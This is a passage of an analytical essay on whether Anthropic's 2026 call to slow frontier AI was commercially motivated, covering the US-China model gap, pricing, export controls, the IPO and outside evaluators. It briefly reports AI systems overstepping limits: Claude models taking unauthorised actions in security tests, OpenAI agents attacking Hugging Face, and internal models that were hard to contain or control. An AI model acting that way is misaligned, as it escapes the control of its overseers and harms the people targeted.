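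The steep falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares suggest that investors saw K3 as an immediate threat to other Chinese developers as well. Goldman Sachs thought the falls reflected doubts about prices and about how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead of the others, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026).

### The gap in months

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago an American model reached the score that the best Chinese model has on a given day. For example, Moonshot released the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. A developer can therefore look almost level on the day it releases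 a model and clearly behind a few months later.

The research group Epoch AI repeats this calculation for every day and averages the results. It uses its own index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. The index estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope *a* for each benchmark. It then predicts the model's score as:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, it can compare models that weren't run on exactly the same tests.

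The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), made a separate estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The main results are:

| Period or date | Source | Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
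| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3, on a second Artificial Analysis index | 95 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the same second index | 93 days |

The two estimates by scaling01 differ because the indexes measure different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and K3 is strong at coding. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index as a measure of general ability. But the Artificial Analysis index may be more relevant to the charge that Anthropic fears competition, because businesses pay Anthropic largely for coding and agents.

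The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the institute made the measurements. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a similar gap for a later Zhipu model, GLM-5.3.

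Some reports give the gap in test scores as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. The figures evidently don't share a scale, and they don't show how long a Chinese developer would need to close the gap.

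People on both sides of the dispute cited figures of around three to six months, but not all for the same thing. According to Hu Xijin, David Sacks said the United States would lose its advantage in three to six months. Zheng cited the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who estimated after visiting Moonshot's office in Beijing that Chinese models were three to five months behind. Most general estimates of the gap since July are in or near the range of three to six months.

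Those are different claims, because the leader keeps improving while the follower catches up. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview between December 2026 and March 2027, roughly nine to eleven months after Anthropic announced it in April. scaling01's trend lines gave no date for China overtaking the United States on Epoch AI's index, but they crossed in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index.

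Raschka and scaling01 both note that American companies may also have had stronger models they hadn't released. Such models would matter for military and scientific uses, but customers choose between the models they can buy.

### Users, downloads and prices

According to a spring 2026 report that the Global Times cites, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models. Developers had also made more than 113,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

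Downloads are a poor guide to revenue because they are free. One download might serve thousands of people or never be used, and automated systems can download the same files repeatedly. Claude is a closed model, so a business that spends millions of dollars on it adds nothing to the American share of downloads. The 41% therefore shows that Chinese developers were doing well among users of open models, but it doesn't measure how many customers they had taken from Anthropic.

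Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily compare and switch between models, comes closer to measuring actual use. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, released its first MiMo models in 2025. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that OpenRouter handled. Zheng says that Chinese models handled more than half of the requests from American business users on the site. But easy switching probably attracts customers who are unusually sensitive to price, and large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or a cloud provider.

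Gul also argues that American companies face dozens of capable Chinese developers rather than one main rival. LongCat 2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, reached OpenRouter's top three in the month of its release. Having so many competitors makes the pressure on prices harder to remove, since many would remain if one Chinese company failed.

K3 cost an average of $2.30 per million tokens, compared with $1.40 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $0.90 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, according to The Standard. K3 was expensive for a Chinese model, but it cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Zheng says it cost less than a tenth as much as Fable 5. If both comparisons used the same method, Fable 5 would have cost more than six times as much as Opus 4.8, so Axios and Zheng probably calculated the price differently.

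The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz writes that Moonshot's published results came from running the model at maximum effort, which typically takes many more tokens than Fable 5 uses in similar tests. If K3 needed two-thirds more tokens than Opus 4.8 for the same job, its 40% discount would disappear. Few companies could save money by running K3 themselves. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that it needs Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack.

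### Anthropic's sales

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly while Chinese models were catching up. It was running at $47 billion a year in May, according to Fortune (2026), and had passed $65 billion a year by 21 August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is an increase of more than a third in about three months, and K3 was available for the last five weeks of that period.

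Anthropic's growth slowed from July to September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz thought growth was probably picking up again by late October. Chinese competition might explain some of the slowdown, but OpenAI also released two major models in those months, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Very fast growth is also hard to sustain at Anthropic's size, whatever competitors do.

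Anthropic's existing customers were still spending far more than before. Sacra (2026), an investor research site, puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900% for the first nine months of 2026. This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's earlier spending, usually from a year before, and counts customers who left as spending nothing. At 900%, the group was spending about nine times as much. Some of those customers may have moved part of their work to Chinese models, but there is no sign of it in the total.

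PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an investor analysis from before K3, suggests why cheaper models hadn't hurt Anthropic more. It gives Claude Code's share of the business coding market as 54%. Companies had built the tool into their software testing and compliance systems, so replacing it would take much more than choosing another model. PitchBook thought a benchmark lead lost half its value in six to twelve months, but switching costs lasted longer.

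Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a document for investors filed in October, presents China as a business risk, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). In the filing, Anthropic warns that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and expand faster. The US government could also stop Anthropic from serving more customers with links to China, and the Chinese government could restrict American models in return. Companies list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic was. But it shows that the company expected to lose business under rules that bound only Western developers.

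Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic warned investors its business would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. Those rivals include OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese companies.

### The dispute over restricting Chinese open-weight models

After K3's release, some Americans wanted to discourage or ban the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Zheng reports that Dean Ball, who worked on strategy at OpenAI, suggested that the government create a lot of regulatory risk around these models so that American companies would choose to avoid them. Zheng also says Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they reduce frontier companies' profits, leaving those companies less money to invest in the next generation of models.

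This comes close to openly admitting the commercial fear that the Global Times attributes to Anthropic, although it came from someone at OpenAI. It also complicates the newspaper's argument, because if cheap open models slow frontier AI development, someone who wanted only to slow it would have a reason to welcome them.

Technology companies quickly opposed restrictions. On 22 July, nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups warned the White House that a ban would kill American companies, many of which had built products on Chinese models. Two days later, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Dell, IBM, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Many of them also had commercial reasons to sign, since cheaper models increase demand for chips, servers and cloud services.

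Switching from Chinese models to American open-weight ones would have meant some loss of quality. By Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for K3.1 Pro. Amazon had released Ergo's weights only two days before, so the American alternative available to start-ups in July would have been weaker than Ergo. Some users also need a model they can run on their own machines. Zheng says that while Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, several commercial models refused to process the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

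Anthropic didn't sign the companies' letter. The founder of the start-up Particle said that a ban would force everyone to buy from Anthropic. According to Zheng's summary of a 28 July post, Amodei accepted that open-weight models were a public good and said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on them. But he argued that these models, especially Chinese ones, carried greater risks because a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all models before release.

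Zheng calls this "selective deceleration" (选择性减速) because he thinks the burden falls almost entirely on Chinese and open-weight developers and never on Anthropic. He overstates this, since compulsory tests for all models would apply to Claude. He makes a better point, as did the Global Times' experts, that the tests would weigh most on small developers. Amodei's concern also has some support. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks when the British and American testers asked, and people who download a model can usually remove its safeguards.

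### China's shortage of compute

Chinese developers had achieved all this with much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with less compute can run fewer experiments, train only smaller models, and serve fewer customers at once. Chinese developers had some ways to ease the shortage. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul notes, and trade data suggest that smugglers had moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

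The shortage could still widen the gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, a still-maturing domestic chip industry, and the crackdown on distillation.

A shortage of chips in China only partly protects Anthropic from Chinese competition, because American companies can run Chinese open-weight models on American chips. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. Cloutier and colleagues say this was twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Once Moonshot has published a model's weights, its own lack of compute no longer limits how many people can use that model, and mainly affects how good its next one will be.

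### Whether the threat could supply a motive

Chinese competition gave Anthropic a plausible reason to worry about its future prices, even though its sales were still growing. Cloutier and colleagues think that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They found that the time open models took to catch up had roughly halved with each new era of AI. If customers came to treat models as interchangeable, Anthropic would have to cut its prices. It had a lot to lose from cheap competitors because, by Mowshowitz's reading, it had committed to spend about $800 billion on compute, which is more than twelve years of revenue at the August rate.

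Still, the controls on chips and distillation that Amodei requested would help Anthropic's sales only later, by weakening Chinese companies' future models. Export controls couldn't withdraw K3 or stop American hosts from selling access to it. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have protected Anthropic's sales sooner and more directly. Others in Washington and the AI industry were already considering such restrictions, but Amodei said he wasn't asking for a ban.

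## Whether the plan would favour American companies over Chinese ones

Whether Amodei's plan would help or hurt American companies against Chinese ones depends on how much each measure slows developers in each country, whatever his motives. Pacing limits and embedded evaluators would apply to American companies first, while chip controls and action against distillation would mostly slow Chinese ones.

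### What each measure would do

Pacing limits would slow the democracies' frontier AI companies, nearly all of which are American. Parrack envisions a cap on the compute companies use for research, but not on the compute they use to serve customers. Under such a cap, Anthropic could keep selling Claude as before, but its next models would improve more slowly. Chinese developers would have more time to catch up, so *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made the opposite accusation from the one in the Global Times.

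Parrack doubts that American companies would lose much, because accidents also delay them. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Avoiding delays of that length would make up for part of a long slowdown, but probably not all of it.

Embedded evaluators wouldn't slow research much by themselves. They would take up some staff time, and a company might delay a model if the evaluators found a fault. They would mainly make pacing limits harder to evade, so they would most constrain a company that had promised to slow down but didn't intend to. Chinese companies would host evaluators only if Beijing agreed.

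Chip controls slow Chinese developers by limiting their compute, and equipment controls make it harder for China to produce substitutes. But the controls cost some American companies money. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and his administration expects this to increase American chipmakers' market share (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). Amodei would stop those sales, which would benefit Anthropic at Nvidia's expense.

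A crackdown on distillation would slow the Chinese developers that rely on it. In July Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The effect on American developers would depend on how lawmakers defined the offence. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding cites Nathan Lambert's argument that Anthropic's broad language could harm the American AI industry.

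### An illustration

A simple calculation can show how these measures might combine. It measures the gap between the two countries in months of progress at today's American pace:

gap after *t* months = starting gap + (American pace − Chinese pace) × *t*

A pace of 1.0 is today's American pace, so a country at 0.7 takes ten months to make the progress America now makes in seven. The starting gap is six months, at the upper end of most estimates for the second half of 2026. The other numbers are invented for illustration. China's pace of 1.0 already includes the effect of existing export controls, so "new controls" means whatever Amodei's measures would add.

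| Policy | American pace | Chinese pace | Gap after 20 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No slowdown, no new controls | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 months |
| Slowdown only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 months |
| Slowdown and new controls | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8 months |
| New controls only | 1.0 | 0.6 | 14 months |

The slowdown shortens the United States' lead by six months and the controls lengthen it by eight, whether each is adopted alone or with the other. Any American advantage from the plan therefore comes from the controls, which must cut China's pace below 0.7 for the lead to grow.

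The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would progress just as fast if American ones slowed down. That is unlikely, because they learn from American research and products, and some of them distil American models. Suppose instead that half of China's progress depends on America's:

Chinese pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × American pace

If the American pace falls to 0.7, the Chinese pace falls to 0.85 without any new controls. The gap then shrinks by 0.15 months each month and takes 40 months to close, twice as long as before. *America First*, an essay published on Substack, supports this version. It uses a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech to argue that coordinated pacing by American companies would probably also slow open models from the rest of the world, though it calls this speculation.

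Action against distillation would weaken that connection. If it halved the part of China's progress that depends on America's, the Chinese pace would be 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.675, and the gap after 20 months would be 6.5 months. American companies could then slow down and keep their lead. But an American slowdown would also do less to slow China, because Chinese companies would be learning less from American models.

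Both versions leave out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, in which case neither country's pace would stay constant. They also leave out the theft of American models, which could quickly erase the lead. Parrack notes that American companies are not on track to secure their models against a foreign government.

### What this means for the containment charge

Someone who wanted only to hold China back would ask for the controls without the slowdown. In the illustration, the controls alone produce an American lead of 14 months, and adding the slowdown reduces it to eight. This counts against the claim in Qi's article that both American camps are trying to contain China.

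The Global Times could reply that the combined plan still leaves the United States further ahead than at the start. Over the 20 months, American companies would lose six months of progress and Chinese companies eight. Washington would also be imposing a slowdown on China, whereas the Americans would have chosen their own. If the US government adopted the controls but not the limits on American companies, the gap would grow to 14 months.

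If Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, Amodei's case for the controls is weaker. In the linked version, American companies could stay at 0.7 of their normal pace for 40 months before losing their lead. His plan doesn't allow them to lose it, but they would gain 12 months for safety work, the lower end of the extra year or two he wants, without any new restrictions on China.

Companies could also slow their public releases while continuing at full speed in private. *America First* points out that releasing new capabilities more slowly doesn't necessarily mean radically slower internal progress. Chinese developers would then have fewer new models to distil, and the hidden American lead could grow. This would fit the newspaper's suspicions much better than a real slowdown would. Embedded evaluators would make the private progress harder to hide.

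### How far export controls have slowed Chinese AI

In the illustration, new controls cut China's pace by 40%. Washington has restricted chip sales since October 2022, so there is some evidence on whether a cut that large is realistic. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticises those first controls, says one of their purposes was to slow China's progress.

China is short of compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. Parrack more recently put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about nine to one, and Anthropic cites a study that projects a ratio of roughly 11 to one if the United States tightens its restrictions.

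Export controls explain only part of this shortage. Chinese companies also have less money to spend, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Without the controls, Chinese developers would have bought more American chips, but probably still far fewer than their American competitors.

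China's shortage of chips has held back its best models less than many people expected. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote that if technical trends held, the gap in capability should widen as export controls increasingly hindered China. It also expected the American advantage to reinforce itself. Over the following year, however, most measurements showed Chinese models staying close or catching up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. The measured lead was only a few months, so Chinese developers must have made up much of the difference in other ways, such as distillation, more efficient methods or rented and smuggled chips.

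RAND also argues that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still train a few good ones. Such a country has more trouble running many experiments, supporting many leading companies and serving customers abroad. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one laboratory can nearly match the Americans. Export controls may therefore limit China's AI industry as a whole more than they limit its best model.

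We can't tell from any of this how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying restricted American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" impact. The executive had a business interest in buying the chips, and Anthropic was arguing for its own position, but they agreed that the chips matter even though they wanted opposite policies.

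Parrack's estimates give a rough idea of what it would take to cut China's pace by 40%. He thinks a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast. On those figures, speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If the same relationship held for cuts, slowing China by 40% would mean depriving its laboratories of nearly two-thirds of the compute they would otherwise have. That is a lot to expect from closing gaps in existing controls, although action against distillation would add to the effect. A 30% reduction in pace, enough to preserve the lead during the slowdown in the illustration, would require cutting compute by about half.

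### Whether the controls have helped China's chipmakers

Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. In written testimony for a House committee hearing, Kyle Chan said that China was "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". Anthropic replies to this kind of concern by noting that Beijing's main chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, began years before the controls. So the controls didn't start the effort, but they may have strengthened it, since a company that can't buy from Nvidia is more likely to buy from Huawei.

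So far, the effort hasn't closed the gap in hardware. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that the American advantage is expanding rapidly and that controls on chipmaking equipment limit the quality and quantity of China's advanced chips. SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, gets fewer usable chips from each wafer than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, and its chips perform worse. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic says China can't yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

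This evidence supports Amodei for about the next two years, but he expects AI to matter most geopolitically over three to five years. The controls could look less successful towards the end of that period if Chinese chipmakers improve. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which looks ahead to 2035, criticises Washington's belief that it could "lock in" its lead.

Chinese companies might also succeed without leading at the frontier. Chan says that limits on compute and capital, along with government priorities, have pushed them towards efficient models, wider adoption and AI in physical machines. A gap of months in frontier progress is a poor predictor of who sells more robots or cheap business software.

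### Audits, tests and smaller companies

Liu Dian argued in the Global Times that tests and audits burden smaller companies most. The usual answer is to exempt those companies. In June Amodei proposed outside testing for the largest models, which few companies can afford to train. For example, if testing cost $50 million a year and applied only to developers that spent at least $1 billion a year on compute, it would add no more than 5% to that spending. A start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. Lawmakers would need to update the threshold, though, because a rule based on a fixed amount of training compute would gradually reach smaller companies if computing kept getting cheaper.

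Liu Dian's argument also doesn't apply well to pacing limits. A limit on how fast the frontier advances restrains the companies already there and gives both smaller American companies and Chinese ones more time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if it also held back the companies behind them, for instance by giving every company the same cap on annual improvement.

Exempting small companies wouldn't solve the problem for open-weight developers. Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, a strict test would have to consider what the model could do without them. A closed model might therefore pass while an equally capable open one failed. This would affect Chinese developers more because they rely more on open release, although Anthropic says some now keep their best models closed.

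American law couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that had failed such a test, but it could stop American cloud companies from offering it. A start-up in San Francisco that had built its product on the model would then have to replace the model, while a competitor in Singapore could keep using it.

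## What the timing and Anthropic's conduct show about its motives

On 11 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest in history. Amodei published his call for a slowdown the next day. The Global Times treated the timing as a sign of a commercial motive, but the essay also came shortly after several alarming events. The timing therefore fits more than one explanation, and Anthropic's conduct over the next three months is better evidence of its motives.

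### The weeks before the essay

Over the summer, Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Anthropic had deliberately run these tests without the models' normal cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how Claude behaves for customers. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had responded by pausing some training and moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and the reassigned teams had to meet security targets before returning. A day later, Fortune (2026) added that Anthropic had begun moving the engineers in April and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

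On 26 August, METR published its investigation of the more serious incident at OpenAI. By then, pressure was also coming from inside the industry. Employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which Amodei's essay links to. Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly criticized the race in the same week as the essay.

This pressure could have influenced Amodei for commercial as well as moral reasons. In his November essay, he says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. A company that depends on such people has a business reason to listen when they're worried.

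The share offering had been under way for longer than the newspaper's account suggests. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and its shares began trading on 19 November. An essay published at any time in those 171 days would have been close to some step in the offering. Amodei is also unlikely to have written such a long essay overnight in response to a news report. He could have planned it around the offering, but the one-day gap is weak evidence that he did.

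Several events before the essay, including the release of Kimi K3 in July, fit the timing equally well, so we can't tell from the dates which one motivated Amodei. The dates can only rule out causes that came after the essay.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and its researcher Marina Favaro had already written in June that it would be "good for the world" to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. K3 therefore can't have sparked Anthropic's interest in a slowdown. But the June statement came as Anthropic was filing draft papers for an IPO, and the journalist Tae Kim was already accusing the company of scaring people, as The Executive Brief also reports.

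Zhang Xiaorong, one of the Global Times' experts, suggested that the essay might help Anthropic sell shares by letting it present any weakening in revenue growth as "responsible leadership" on safety. Growth did slow that quarter, but revenue still rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so there wasn't much weakness to excuse. Li Yuhua notes that shares in chip and AI infrastructure companies fell when the discussion of a slowdown began. A call that frightens AI investors would probably make Anthropic's shares harder to sell, unless investors don't expect the company to slow down.

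### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in the prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

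Length is a poor measure of emphasis in a filing like this, though. Mowshowitz read it closely and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. If Amodei had meant his warning to promote the shares, Anthropic would probably have emphasized it more in the filing.

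According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow frontier development on its own. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence of what the company planned in October than a chief executive's essay. The statement is consistent with Amodei's September essay, but it would also have reassured investors that Anthropic didn't intend to fall behind.

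Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The shares rose 17% that day, giving the company a value of roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Reuters had reported in September that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune.

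In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman's decision to rule out listing OpenAI in 2026, which he announced on the day of Amodei's essay, gives this objection some force. He named safety work as an important reason, although Li suspects he also wanted to avoid scrutiny of OpenAI's losses. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the offering, so it didn't need the money immediately, but its future bills for computing power were far larger.

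Public shareholders gained little power to stop Anthropic from slowing down. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust can elect a majority of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Amodei therefore can't easily blame shareholders if Anthropic goes too fast, though a falling share price could still make it harder for the company to raise money and keep staff.

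### The outside evaluators

A company's conduct is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would not have thought it worth the expense. Li reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group. A company that expected to profit from regulation would have reason to spend that money even if it didn't believe the rules were needed.

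Anthropic began to carry out its promise on evaluators within a week. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. For Anthropic, that minimum would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the models.

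The arrangement with METR, a non-profit, came closer to what Amodei had described. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The METR team's six members had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove confidential information.

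METR published its first results under this access three weeks later, on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Granting the access thus hurt Anthropic slightly, because outsiders publicly questioned its judgement on the danger Amodei was warning about.

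Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning, however. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a sensible safety precaution that also protects trade secrets.

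Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR couldn't restrain Anthropic at all. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end METR's access. Karpf adds that bank supervisors have influence because governments can impose serious penalties, which METR can't.

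The ties haven't stopped METR from publishing its disagreement. But the other objections stand, because an evaluator without legal powers can only report what it finds. The access was useful evidence that Anthropic would let outsiders look, as Amodei had promised.

### New models and computing contracts

Anthropic kept releasing stronger models after the essay. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared in September and Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-November. Meanwhile, the company had better models that it used only internally, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes. The scores below come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index:

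| Model | Date in 2026 | Available to customers | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Fable 5 | June | Yes | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Yes | 174.6 |
| Unnamed | August | No | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | 177.4 |
| Unnamed | September | No | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | By mid-November | Yes | 179.4 |
| Unnamed | November | No | 186.3 |

The best internal model's score rose 6 points between August and September, and another 4.5 over the next two months. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic had probably planned the November model well before the essay. Still, Anthropic's progress by November was not obviously slower than in the summer, when Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 by 4.7 points in about two months.

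Keeping the November model from customers presumably cost Anthropic some revenue, but perhaps not much, because Fable 5.2 already scored above OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the real difference could be smaller. Holding back a release also does little to reduce the danger that most worries Amodei, since a company can still use the model internally to build the next one.

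Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The report supports the view that people inside Anthropic believed the warnings, but the company's reply didn't commit it to doing either.

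The Global Times also points to Anthropic's contracts for computing power:

- more than $100 billion to Amazon Web Services over ten years
- $45 billion to Nscale
- $35 billion to Lambda, a company backed by Nvidia
- about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX

Li dates the Amazon commitment to April and the SpaceX deal to May, months before the essay. The contracts are weaker evidence than the newspaper suggests, because companies also need computing power to serve customers, and a company that trained new models less often could use more of its chips for that. But the payments will make a long slowdown harder. SpaceX alone would receive $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

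### Whether a sincere company would have stopped alone

The Global Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. That was an overstatement, since Axios had reported Anthropic's partial training pause more than two weeks earlier. But Axios also noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping, and critics asked why Anthropic would continue if it believed its own warning.

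In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development, even alone, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company substantially changed the policy on 24 February 2026, mainly because the risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down and others didn't.

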